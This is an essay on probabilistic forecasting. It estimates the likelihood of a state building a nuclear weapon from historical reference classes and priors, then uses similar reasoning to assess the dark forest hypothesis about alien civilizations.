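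Some forecasts failed because forecasters assumed that people would adopt a technology once it was feasible. Kahn and Wiener expected people to use nuclear explosives for digging and mining. The United States had shown that this was possible in 1962, when it used one to make a crater about 100 metres deep. But hardly anyone wanted to live near such a project, and the idea came to nothing. Forecasts of a world full of nuclear powers failed for a similar reason, because some countries that could build a bomb chose not to.

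A single date for "the technology" is a warning sign in a forecast. New Space Economy recommends separate forecasts for feasibility, a prototype, operational use, commercial adoption and a wider economic effect. Concorde carried passengers from 1976, but only 14 of the aircraft ever entered airline service, so the forecast that supersonic flight would become ordinary travel failed. For a dangerous weapon, the early stages matter most, because even 14 nuclear missiles would be a serious threat.

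**Some forecasts wrongly assume that the leader won't grow.** If a follower with half the leader's output grows by 5% a year, it will reach the leader's *present* output in 14 years. But if the leader grows by 3% a year, the follower will need about 35 years to catch up. A forecast that gives a growth rate for only one side may be making this mistake.

Forecasts that a follower will catch up can also fail because the leader changes what it produces. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in steel production during the 1970s, after decades of treating steel as a measure of industrial strength. By then American industry was moving into computers and microelectronics, where the Soviet Union was far behind. But for a leader worried about a particular weapon, this error is the least important of the four, because a follower can reach dangerous technology without catching up.

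## How can the record be turned into a probability?

A leader can turn the record of past projects into a forecast with fairly simple arithmetic. It is harder to choose which cases to count and to allow for how few there are. One workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the event and the date.
2. Choose two or three reference classes.
3. Split the question into whether the society will try, whether it will succeed and how long that will take.
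4. Adjust for outside help, industry and organisation.
5. Combine the parts into one probability.
6. Update it as time passes and evidence arrives.
7. Record the forecast so that someone can score it.

Suppose an industrial state has had the means to build nuclear weapons for 40 years and has shown no sign of trying. The leader wants to know how likely the state is to have a nuclear explosive within ten years. The event to forecast is the first successful test, or the first usable weapon if there is no test, as in Hymans's list of 17 projects.

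Three reference classes seem relevant. Seven of the 17 projects produced a bomb within ten years. Only one of the ten projects begun since 1970 did. The four industrial powers that started early (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France) all built one within six years.

All three groups have faults. The full list mixes two very different periods, and none of the later projects took place in an advanced industrial economy. The four early projects are a very small sample, and anyone who picks them already knows that they succeeded.

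### Will it try, and will it succeed in time?

The probability of a bomb by the deadline is

P(tries) × P(succeeds, if it tries) × P(finishes in time, if it succeeds).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the state tries, and that it would start at once. On the full list, 10 of 17 projects succeeded and 7 of those 10 finished within ten years, so the chance that the state succeeds within ten years is 0.2 × 10/17 × 7/10, or about 8%. Using only projects since 1970, it is 0.2 × 3/10 × 1/3, or 2%. The last two factors multiply to 7/17 for the full list and 1/10 since 1970. These are shares of all projects, including those that failed, so multiplying them by the success rate again would count the failures twice.

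Splitting the question into many more steps tends to push the answer towards zero. Davidson (2021) found this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* while estimating when artificial intelligence might do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. One simple rule gave a 20% chance by 2036. When he assumed that two independent goals remained instead of one, the chance fell to 4%, and with three it fell to 0.8%. Most of this drop comes from assuming that the goals are independent. In a weapons project, a state whose managers handle one task well will probably handle the next one well too, so it is safer to use a few broad factors.

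### What if it starts later, or has already started?

The state might not start at once. If *F*(*d*) is the share of past projects that had produced a bomb within *d* years of the decision, then

P(bomb within 10 years) = sum over *s* of P(starts *s* years from now) × *F*(10 − *s*).

The table keeps the 20% chance of an attempt and changes only when it starts.

| Start of the attempt | Bomb within 5 years (all 17) | Bomb within 10 years (all 17) | Bomb within 10 years (since 1970) |
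|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.5% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| Equally likely in each of the next ten years | 0.7% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Five years from now | 0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Five years ago in secret, no bomb yet | 5.7% | 7.1% | 0% |

Assuming the project could start at any time in the decade halves the ten-year probability calculated from the full list. If the project started secretly five years ago, the chance of a bomb within five years is higher, but the chance within ten is slightly lower. The fastest projects would already have finished, so a project still running after five years is probably not one of them.

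The last row assumes the leader is sure that the state has no bomb yet. Israel and South Africa both kept finished weapons secret. If this state could do the same, the chance that it has a bomb ten years from now is 20% × 8/17, or 9.4%, which includes a 3.5% chance that it already has one.

The final column shows how unreliable small samples are. A start five years from now looks as dangerous as a start today because the one quick success, South Africa's, took exactly five years. A start six years from now would give an estimate of zero. Neither result is credible, and fitting a smooth curve is one way to avoid them.

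### Constant and rising hazard rates

With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance that the event has happened within *t* years is

1 − e^(−λ*t*).

If the hazard rate instead rises steadily from zero, so that it equals *ct* after *t* years, the chance is

1 − e^(−*ct*²/2).

Here are both curves for the seven projects begun before 1970, fitted to their average time of 7.6 years (λ = 0.132 and *c* = 0.0274).

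| Share finished within | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0% | 29% | 86% |
| Constant hazard | 23% | 48% | 73% |
| Rising hazard | 5% | 29% | 75% |

The constant rate is far too high in the early years, because nobody can assemble a weapon before the factories have made the material for it. The rising rate fits those years much better, but it is too high for old projects. With this value of *c*, a project that had run for 30 years would have a 57% chance of finishing in the next year, yet Libya had been trying for 33 years when it gave up.

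A more realistic curve for the chance of success in the next year would start very low, climb to a peak and then slowly decline. Davidson got this shape from models in which a project has to complete several steps in order. The chance declines after the peak because a long run of failure suggests that the remaining steps are hard.

A constant rate is more suitable for the wait before a project starts, because a new ruler or a frightening war can come in any year, and a state doesn't get steadily closer to a decision the way a factory under construction gets closer to completion. But the rate still has to be estimated, and this state has never started a project that could be used to estimate it.

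### Laplace's rule of succession

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. After *S* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success on the next trial is

(*S* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

*J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) derives the rule for an unbroken run of successes. The derivation assumes that, before any trials, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* successes in a row, high rates are more likely than low ones, and the average rate, weighted by probability, is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record.

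This works reasonably well when the trials are separate projects. None of the nine later projects still running after five years succeeded in the next ten years, so the rule gives 1/11, or 9%. It raises 1 in 10 to 17%, but barely changes 7 in 17, which goes from 41% to 42%.

Laplace's rule is harder to apply to years, because the choice of a year as the unit is arbitrary. After 40 years without a weapons project, counting each year as a trial gives a 1/42 chance that one starts next year and a 19.6% chance that one starts within ten years. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows the problem with two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes for a decade and want the chance of another quiet decade. The one who treats the decade as a single trial gets 2/3, while the one who treats it as ten trials gets 11/21. With ever shorter trials, the answer approaches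 1/2.

Sevilla and Erdil avoid the problem by putting a probability distribution on the hazard rate itself. They use the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(*a* − 1) e^(−*b*λ).

One can think of *a* as a number of events and *b* as a number of years observed before the real record begins. After *S* events in *T* years, *a* becomes *a* + *S* and *b* becomes *b* + *T*. The expected hazard rate is then (*a* + *S*)/(*b* + *T*), and

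P(no event in the next *t* years) = (1 + *t*/(*b* + *T*))^−(*a* + *S*).

For an event that has never happened, their recommendation amounts to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. After forty years without a project starting, the chance that one starts within the next ten is then 1 − (1 + 10/40)^−1, or exactly 20%, the figure used in the example. Measuring time in days or decades doesn't change the result.

This estimate is probably too high. The same formula gives a state in its second year of being able to build a bomb a 91% chance of starting within ten years, yet most states with the means have never tried. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule works poorly when the record is still short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Davidson makes the same complaint about Laplace's rule, which gives any ambitious research project a 50% chance of success in its first year.

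The rule also starts by giving every possible success rate equal weight. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* suggests that Laplace should perhaps have given extra weight to "always" and "never" when he applied the rule to the sunrise. A forecaster should probably give extra weight to "never" for weapons projects, since some states may have no reason to start one.

The rule can also give too low a probability. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule ignores improvements in technology that make the event more likely each year. If bombs get cheaper, 40 years without an incident are weaker evidence that the next year will be safe.

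### Putting some information into the prior

Davidson's remedy is to start from a more sensible guess. He puts a beta distribution on the chance of success per trial, which is close to using a gamma distribution on the hazard rate. The forecaster chooses two numbers. One is the chance that the first trial succeeds, written 1/*N*. The other, *v*, is the number of imaginary successes, which controls how quickly failures change the estimate. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

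1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/100, then after 50 failures the chance on the next trial falls to 1/150 when *v* is 1, to 1/600 when *v* is 0.1 and only to 1/105 when *v* is 10. Davidson prefers a *v* between 0.5 and 1 for AI. A higher *v* makes sense when the past cases closely resemble each other and the current case.

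*N* usually matters more. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, including famous mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that a serious research field was trying to build. He gave the most weight to the classes most like AI. Raising the first-trial chance from 1/1000 to 1/100 increased his estimate for 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%. He admits the choice is highly subjective.

For the industrial state, the CIA's 1963 list offers a rough value. Six of the countries on it were thought able to build a bomb but had not yet started: Canada, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Only India started within ten years. When *v* is 1, the chance of a start within *t* years, after *n* quiet ones, is

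*t*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *t*).

*N* has to be 51 for the chance of a start in the first ten years to be one in six. After 40 quiet years, the chance of a start in the next ten is then 10/(50 + 40 + 10), or 10%, which is half the figure from the uninformed rule.

One country out of six is very little evidence, so it helps to check the estimate against the wider record. If the leader is watching 30 such states, a 20% chance for each implies six new projects in a decade. Hymans's list has ten in roughly 40 years, or about 2.5 a decade. Even a 10% chance implies three a decade, slightly more than the record shows.

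This kind of prior misleads when the conditions behind the record change. Suppose the state stayed quiet for 40 years because an ally protected it, and the ally has just left. Those years are then a poor guide to the next ten. Davidson's method allows for this by restarting the count of years, which raises the chance from 10% to 17%. The true figure may be higher, because most of the six countries used to choose *N* also had American protection.

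The method also leaves out visible progress. Davidson's central estimate for AI was 8% by 2036, and he deliberately ignored how capable the systems already were and how fast they were improving. That was reasonable as a starting point, but a leader who can see a half-built weapons plant should give the plant more weight than the number of uneventful years before it.

### Combining the parts

This estimate assumes a 10% chance that a project starts during the decade, spread evenly over the years. Averaged over the possible starting years, the share of projects that would finish before the decade ends is 20% on the full list, 6% for projects since 1970 and about 63% for the early industrial four. Multiplying each share by 10% gives the probability that a project both starts and finishes within the decade, which is 2%, 0.6% and about 6% respectively.

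Industry and organisation affect how much weight each class deserves. A rich state with professional officials looks more like the early four. If its ruler promotes loyal people over competent ones, it looks more like the later ten. Equal weights give 3%, while putting two-thirds of the weight on the early four gives nearly 5%.

It is easier to treat outside help as time saved. If an ally's help takes two years off the project, the share of projects on the full list that finish in time rises from 20% to 28%. This adjustment should cover only help beyond what past projects had. The Soviet Union had spies and Pakistan had Chinese blueprints, so the list already reflects a good deal of help.

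The leader may also have missed a project. If the chance of a start in the past five years was about 5%, and the leader would have noticed 60% of such projects by now, there is about a 2% chance that one is under way unnoticed. On the full list, 5 of the 14 projects still running after five years succeeded in the next ten, so the possibility of a missed project adds about 0.7 percentage points. The total is roughly 4%. Someone else could follow the same steps and reasonably get 1% or 8%, mostly by weighting the classes differently.

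### Why not add up the tasks?

An engineer might prefer to estimate the time from a list of the weapons project's tasks. Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006) did this in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, using the critical-path method. An analyst gives each task a duration and notes which tasks have to wait for others. The chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest sets the finishing date. They estimated that the project would take at least 338 weeks, or six and a half years, and at least 260 weeks if the state had twice the resources.

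Both numbers are the shortest feasible times for a given budget. The model's schedule puts the work in the order that finishes soonest and adds resources where they save the most time. Real projects also lose time to false starts, quarrels and staff who hide bad news. The United States and the Soviet Union still took less time than both figures, because a superpower in a hurry could spend far more than the budget in the model.

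A critical path based on average task times can underestimate how long a project will take, even if every average is realistic. Suppose two tasks run side by side, and each independently has an equal chance of taking two years or four. Each averages three years, so a plan based on averages allows three. But the project has to wait for the slower task, and the chance that at least one takes four years is three in four, so the project takes 3.5 years on average. With ten such tasks, the average is almost exactly four years.

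Later models handle part of this. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) adds an opponent who delays chosen tasks. The state sees the delays and changes its plan to finish as soon as it still can, so the answer is again a minimum duration. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) has the state minimise the project's *expected* duration instead, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. But an expected duration assumes that the project eventually finishes, and many projects don't.

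Task models are still useful to a leader because they give a date before which a bomb is very unlikely and show which delays would matter. Like the American estimates for Iran, though, they don't show whether the state will decide to start.

### Which observations should change the estimate?

An observation matters to the extent that it is more likely if there is a project than if there isn't. The ratio of those two chances is the *likelihood ratio*, and

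new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the state's nuclear physicists stop publishing, as American and British physicists did during the Second World War. The leader thinks this would happen in 40% of states with a secret project and in 10% of states without one, perhaps because of a budget cut or a commercial secret. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds of a secret project rise from 1:49 (2%) to 4:49 (about 7.5%). The ten-year probability of a bomb rises from roughly 4% to between 5% and 6%.

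If the physicists keep publishing, the ratio is 60/90, or two-thirds, and the probability of a project falls only from 2% to 1.3%. In this example, continued publication is much weaker evidence against a project than silence is for one.

| Observation | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The government creates a secret agency with a large budget and many physicists | Raise the chance of a start a great deal |
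| A protector leaves, or a rival gets the bomb | Raise the chance of a start, and give less weight to the quiet years |
| The state buys equipment with no plausible civilian use | Raise the chance of a start and shorten the expected project |
| Students go abroad to study physics | Very little, because many states with no interest in weapons send them too |
| The state opens a civilian research reactor | Very little, because most of the slow projects since 1970 had one |
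| A known project produces nothing in its first two years | Almost nothing, because no state has ever finished that quickly |
| A second agency repeats a report from the same source | Nothing |

The last mistake is easy to make. If two agencies report the physicists' silence and the leader multiplies by 4 for each report, the chance of a secret project rises to 25%, even though both agencies reported the same fact.

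The passage of time is also evidence, though usually weak. If the state goes another ten years without starting, its chance of starting in the following decade falls only from 10% to 9%.

A long wait should also change how much weight each reference class gets. Suppose a known project has run for ten years without a bomb, and the leader began with equal weights on the full list and the later ten. The chance of waiting that long was 59% based on the full list and 90% based on the later ten, so the weights should move to about 40% and 60% respectively. Davidson shows that a forecaster who keeps the weights fixed will get different answers to the same question, depending on whether they forecast two years together or one at a time.

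### Keeping score

The leader should write down the event, the deadline as a calendar date, the probability and the number given to each part. A calendar date stays fixed, while "within ten years" moves forward each time someone repeats it. With separate numbers for the start and the duration, the leader can see later which one was wrong.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 4% scores 0.0016 if there is no bomb and about 0.92 if there is.

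One result can't show whether 4% was a better forecast than 8%, and even 30 may not. If each of 30 states independently has a 4% chance of getting a bomb, there is a 29% chance that none of them does. If each has an 8% chance, there is still an 8% chance that none does. So it makes sense to score forecasts of more frequent events as well, such as whether a state will expel inspectors within two years. Those scores can reveal a forecaster who always overestimates the risk, though they won't prove that the ten-year number is right.

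### Where the cost of a mistake belongs

An analyst should report an honest probability and not inflate it to be safe, even though missing a bomb project could be far worse than raising a false alarm. The leader should weigh those consequences when deciding what to do, because the consequences of an error differ from one decision to another, while every decision needs the same probability.

Suppose an unexpected bomb would do the leader 100 units of harm, and its probability is 4%. A warning network would halve that harm and cost the equivalent of 1 unit. It would prevent 2 units of harm on average, so it is worth building. An air strike would certainly prevent the bomb, but would itself do 15 units of harm, including deaths and the risk of a wider war. That is more than the 4 units it would prevent on average, so the strike isn't worth it.

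Now suppose the analyst reports 20% to make the leader take the danger seriously. The network still looks worthwhile. But the strike now appears to save 20 units and lose 15, so the leader starts a war that the honest estimate would not have justified.

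## What should a civilization expect of a distant one it has only just seen?

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), civilizations hide from one another and destroy any others they find. One of their reasons is that a harmless society could become dangerous before anyone has time to respond. Whether that is plausible depends on how far away the society is, how fast a response can travel and, most of all, how the observer found it.

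### The dark forest argument

The novel offers the argument as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilizations in a galaxy old enough to have produced many. Fiction Unbound, a website about speculative fiction, quotes two axioms from the novel and two further ideas, which together give four premises:

1. Every civilization needs above all to survive.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
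3. No civilization can be sure what another intends (the "chain of suspicion").
4. A weaker civilization can overtake a stronger one quickly and without warning (the "technological explosion").

The novel concludes that a civilization should stay hidden and destroy any other it discovers.

*The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival* (Zhang, 2024) describes a chain of suspicion in which civilization A can't tell whether civilization B is benevolent, whether B thinks A is benevolent, or what B thinks A thinks about B. Rival governments on Earth can at least talk, but a civilization that sent a question 50 light-years away would wait a century for the answer.

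Suspicion alone would not make a strong civilization attack a weak one, because the strong one could ignore the other's intentions while it remained weak. The argument therefore also depends on the technological explosion, in which a weak civilization advances quickly. The novel's hero, Luo Ji, points out that humans developed modern technology in about three hundred years, which is almost no time on a cosmic scale. But farming societies had existed for 11,000 years before that. An observer would need to know whether the society it sees has already begun such a period of rapid development.

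Yu and colleagues (2015) turned the argument into an academic paper, *The Dark Forest Rule*. They compare it with Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which people with no government above them have reason to fear everyone else. According to Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, their case rests on the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion. However, the rule Yu and colleagues end with, to hide from unknown risks, is milder than the novel's.

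Naudé also presents the argument as a game. Aliens who have discovered Earth can strike or do nothing. If they do nothing, Earth can later strike or do nothing. Each side gains from destroying the other, because that removes a possible threat, and peace is worth zero to both. Earth would therefore strike if it got the chance, and the aliens strike first because they can foresee this.

The result depends entirely on those payoffs. In this game, contact has no value, strikes always work and nobody else is watching. The game also assumes the technological explosion, since Earth must be able to destroy the aliens by the time its turn comes. To judge that assumption, we need to know how long Earth has before its turn.

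### How much time passes before a response arrives?

Light from a society *d* light-years away is *d* years old when it reaches the observer, and a response travelling at a fraction *v* of light speed takes another *d*/*v* years to get there. By then the society has had

*d* + *d*/*v* = *d*(1 + 1/*v*) years

to make progress. Any time the observer spends deciding and preparing comes on top.

| Distance | At 1% of light speed | At 10% | At nearly light speed |
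|---|---|---|---|
| 5 light-years | 505 years | 55 years | 10 years |
| 50 light-years | 5,050 years | 550 years | 100 years |
| 500 light-years | 50,500 years | 5,500 years | 1,000 years |

If a civilization sees a society 50 light-years away and immediately sends a fleet at a tenth of light speed, the fleet arrives 550 years after the moment it observed, because the light took 50 years to reach it and the trip takes 500. A fleet sent in response to seeing Europe as it was in 1395, when it had no printing presses, would have arrived in 1945, the year of the first atomic bomb.

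### How did the observer find it?

Suppose a society takes 10,000 years to get from farming to the bomb, and an observer 50 light-years away sees it at a random moment in that time. A response sent at a tenth of light speed arrives 550 years after that moment, because the light takes 50 years to reach the observer and the response takes 500 years to travel back. The chance that the society gets the bomb within those 550 years is 550/10,000, or 5.5%. If the response travels at nearly light speed, the delay is about 100 years and the chance falls to 1%. At a tenth of light speed, any society more than about 900 light-years away will have the bomb before the response arrives, because the delay is longer than 10,000 years.

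These figures assume that every society reaches dangerous technology, and as quickly as humans did, but humans are the only known case. If the typical society needs 25,000 years, the 5.5% figure falls to 2.2%. An observer that can tell which stage the society has reached should count from that stage instead. On our timeline, a society with printing presses is about 500 years from dangerous technology.

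The answer changes if the observer found the society through its technology. *Disruption of a Planetary Nitrogen Cycle as Evidence of Extraterrestrial Agriculture*, a 2022 paper on what telescopes might find in the air of distant planets, notes that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) on Earth come almost entirely from industry. Manufacturers began producing them around 1930, fifteen years before the first atomic bomb. An observer 50 light-years away couldn't have noticed them before about 1980, and a ship sent then at a tenth of light speed would get here around 2480. Radio gives little more warning, since the first transatlantic signal came 44 years before the bomb.

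Suppose societies spend 10,000 years farming, then 100 years as industrial societies without the bomb, then 1,000 years with it. Here is what an observer would find if it picked societies at random, first with a telescope that detects all of them equally well and then with one that detects only industrial ones.

| Stage | Detects every society | Detects only industry |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 90% | 0% |
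| Industrial, no bomb yet | 1% | 9% |
| Has the bomb | 9% | 91% |

An observer that can detect only industry will therefore rarely see a society before it has the bomb. The exact percentages depend on how long societies last after they get it, which nobody knows.

A society with no detectable pollution may still be advanced. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) describes several possible futures for our planet. In three of them, people have cleaned up the air until its spectrum is identical to that of Earth before farming. An observer might mistake such a planet for one with life but no technology.

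### Is the other society probably older?

An observer may also be wrong to assume that it is the more advanced side. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, argue that the first civilization we detect will probably be older than ours. They assume that a civilization produces detectable traces for a lifetime *L*, and that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean τ,

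(1/τ)·e^(−*L*/τ).

This is what a constant hazard rate produces. Most civilizations are then short-lived. But one that lasts 10,000 years is ten times as likely to exist when somebody looks as one that lasts 1,000. Weighting each civilization by its lifetime changes the distribution to

(*L*/τ²)·e^(−*L*/τ),

which has a mean of 2τ, twice as long. Kipping and colleagues compare this to an old forest. Trees that live for 1,000 years might be 1% of all those that ever grow there but 10% of those standing on a given day.

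To estimate whether a detected civilization is likely to be older than ours, they have to infer τ, the average lifetime of a technological civilization, from the single fact that humans have lasted this long. If τ could be more than about 2.7 times our own technological age, the other civilization is more likely than not to be older. If τ could be 9.4 times our age, their formula gives a 74% chance, and at 1,000 times it gives 98%. These conditions are easy to meet for us because our technological age is only about a century, counting from the first radio signals. An observer with a million years of technology behind it would have to believe that the average civilization might last almost three million years before it could expect the other one to be older.

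This estimate applies to a trace that gives no clue to its maker's age. Pollution such as CFCs probably comes from a young society, because a civilization could hardly keep polluting its planet for a million years. A huge structure in space probably comes from an old society.

The result would also reverse if long-lived civilizations were so hard to detect that, despite lasting longer, they were less likely to be seen than short-lived ones. Kipping and colleagues think this unlikely, since hiding would take deliberate effort and many resources. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, is less sure that civilizations stay visible. In his model, accelerating technology can shrink the period in which we could detect a civilization to a few decades. By the time its light reached an observer 50 light-years away, the civilization might already have left that period, and what replaced it could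 be far more advanced.

Kipping has since qualified the argument in *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (2025), which suggests that the first civilization we find will probably be unusually "loud", and perhaps unstable or near its end. A civilization that is loud for only a millionth of its lifetime has to emit at least about 1% of its lifetime's observable energy in that period to be easier to find than quieter ones. Kipping says it is unproven that any civilization does this. If some do, the first one we see could be destroying itself and may not last long enough to threaten anyone else.

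### Is it better to wait for a faster ship?

An observer that wants to respond quickly may do better to wait. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, studied travellers who fear that a faster ship will overtake them. Suppose that the journey would take *J* years today and that ships get faster at a rate *g* a year. A ship that leaves after *w* years arrives after

*w* + *J*·e^(−*gw*) years.

This total is smallest when the journey has shrunk to 1/*g* years. Before that point, waiting another year shortens the journey by more than a year, and afterwards by less.

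Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's example of a trip to Barnard's Star, 6 light-years away. If growth continues at 1.4% a year, the best plan is to wait about 635 years and then make the trip in 145. The 145-year trip fits ships that get faster by about 0.7% a year, half the growth rate. This makes sense if the available energy grows by 1.4% a year, because the energy a ship needs rises with the square of its speed. At that rate of improvement, a ship that left today would take almost 12,000 years.

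The same arithmetic applies to the observer 50 light-years away whose ships travel at a tenth of light speed. If its ships get faster by 0.7% a year, it should wait about 180 years before launching, and the trip will then take about 145. The response arrives in about 325 years instead of 500, and the other society has 375 years to progress instead of 550. Waiting stops helping once ships are so fast that later ones can no longer overtake them. *The Incentive Trap* (Centauri Dreams, 2017) discusses René Heller's calculation of that speed. In this example, it is about a third of light speed.

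In a later paper, Kennedy (2013) points out that travellers' technology stops improving once they leave. A ship that takes 500 years arrives with equipment 500 years old, and its crew meets a society that has had 550 years to progress. The travellers' home planet can send newer designs by radio, but the crew would have to build them from what they had brought.

The wait calculation also helps to show how long after building an atomic bomb a civilization might become a threat across interstellar space. Humans had the bomb in 1945, but by Kennedy's figures the best time to leave for Barnard's Star is around 2640, almost 700 years later. Small unmanned probes could leave much sooner. Heller's *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) considers light-driven sails that would reach the Alpha Centauri system 20 years after launch. Nobody knows how small a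 probe could be and still do serious harm.

Kennedy's date assumes that growth continues at 1.4% a year for 635 years, a roughly 7,000-fold increase. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) that civilizations may be unable to sustain exponential growth. If they can't, interstellar weapons would come later or never, and the dark forest argument would lose its premise that civilizations keep expanding.

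### Does danger justify attacking first?

Suppose that an observer expects a society to become dangerous within a few centuries. It would still need several more premises to conclude that it should attack:

- The society would use its weapons against the observer.
- The attack would work against the society as it will be on arrival, not as it looks now.
- The attack wouldn't reveal the observer to someone stronger.
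- Defence would be less effective or cost more.
- The observer's safety matters more than the lives it would destroy.

A little algebra shows how much these matter. Let *p* be the chance that the society becomes able to harm the observer, *q* the chance that it would then attack unprovoked, and *f* the chance that a first strike fails. Without a strike, the observer faces a risk of *pq*. If survivors of a failed strike would certainly retaliate once they could, the risk after a strike is *pf*. Striking reduces the risk only if

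*f* < *q*.

The chance that the society becomes dangerous has dropped out. Even an observer that is certain the society will become dangerous should not strike if the strike is more likely to fail than the society is to attack. If *q* is 10% and *f* is 20%, striking doubles the risk. (A failed strike might also set the survivors back, which would lower *p* and make striking look somewhat better.)

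A technological explosion makes a strike more likely to fail. If a society can go from harmless to dangerous in 300 years, it may be able to defend itself against a ship launched today that takes 500 years to arrive. A near-light-speed weapon would leave it much less time, but still at least 100 years at this distance.

A strike could also give away the attacker's location, and Naudé acknowledges that this would make a civilization careful about striking. If *p* is 50%, *q* is 10% and a strike fails 1% of the time, striking reduces the risk from 5% to 0.5%. A chance of more than 4.5% that a stronger civilization notices and destroys the attacker would outweigh that gain.

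The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, argues that civilizations couldn't hide, because space is mostly transparent and anyone who can build ships to cross it can probably also build very large telescopes. If powerful civilizations destroyed everyone they could see, they should already have found us. One can reply that we wouldn't be here if they had destroyed us, so our survival is weaker evidence than it seems. But our survival still counts against a galaxy full of effective killers, because few societies there would last as long as ours has.

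Noah Smith also argues that if even one civilization in the galaxy destroys others, it makes sense for the rest to hide, but that doesn't make it rational for them to destroy others too. If they all hide, it is unclear who does the killing. Yu and colleagues' revised rule avoids this objection because it recommends only concealment.

Other critics doubt that all civilizations would have the same motives. In *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, by Robin George Andrews, the astrophysicist Moiya McTier points out that even cultures on Earth don't all behave alike, and the astronomer Seth Shostak argues that civilizations so far apart would have little need to compete for resources. Differing motives are a serious problem for the dark forest as an explanation of the silence. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, 2018) observes that such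 explanations have to hold for almost every civilization, and that 99% would not be enough. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford told Andrews that a single civilization might have decided long ago to destroy every other one it found. That would explain the silence without requiring shared motives, but it would again be a reason to hide rather than attack.

Nobody has a good way to estimate *q*. *Estimating the Prevalence of Malicious Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (Caballero, 2025) extrapolates from the invasions humans carried out over the past century. This does produce an estimate, but from only one species, whose members lived close together and could reach each other within days.

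Defenders of the dark forest can argue that *q* is high even among peaceful civilizations, because each may strike out of fear that the other will. Political theorists call this a Hobbesian trap, and Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, apply it to contact with aliens. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, think a crowded galaxy might offer a way out. If civilizations were so rare that a sphere 500 light-years in radius held one on average, the chance of finding one within 50 light-years would be only about 1 in 1,000. Finding a neighbour that close therefore suggests there are many more we haven't seen. Since none of them has destroyed us, something may be preventing attacks, and if both sides reason this way, neither has to strike first. Relying on this argument would be risky, because the others may not have noticed us yet.

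An observer that decides not to strike can keep improving its technology while it watches, and slow weapons would give it longer to prepare. If it sees a society 50 light-years away, and that society becomes able to attack 300 years after the light left, weapons travelling at a tenth of light speed would take another 500 years to arrive. The observer would then have had 750 years to prepare since it first saw the light.

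The observer would have less time to prepare if its clocks ran slow, for example aboard ships travelling close to the speed of light. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) argues that such civilizations are vulnerable to adversaries that emerge quickly, and so have a strong motive to hide or strike first. If their clocks ran at a tenth of the normal rate, they would experience those 750 years as only 75.
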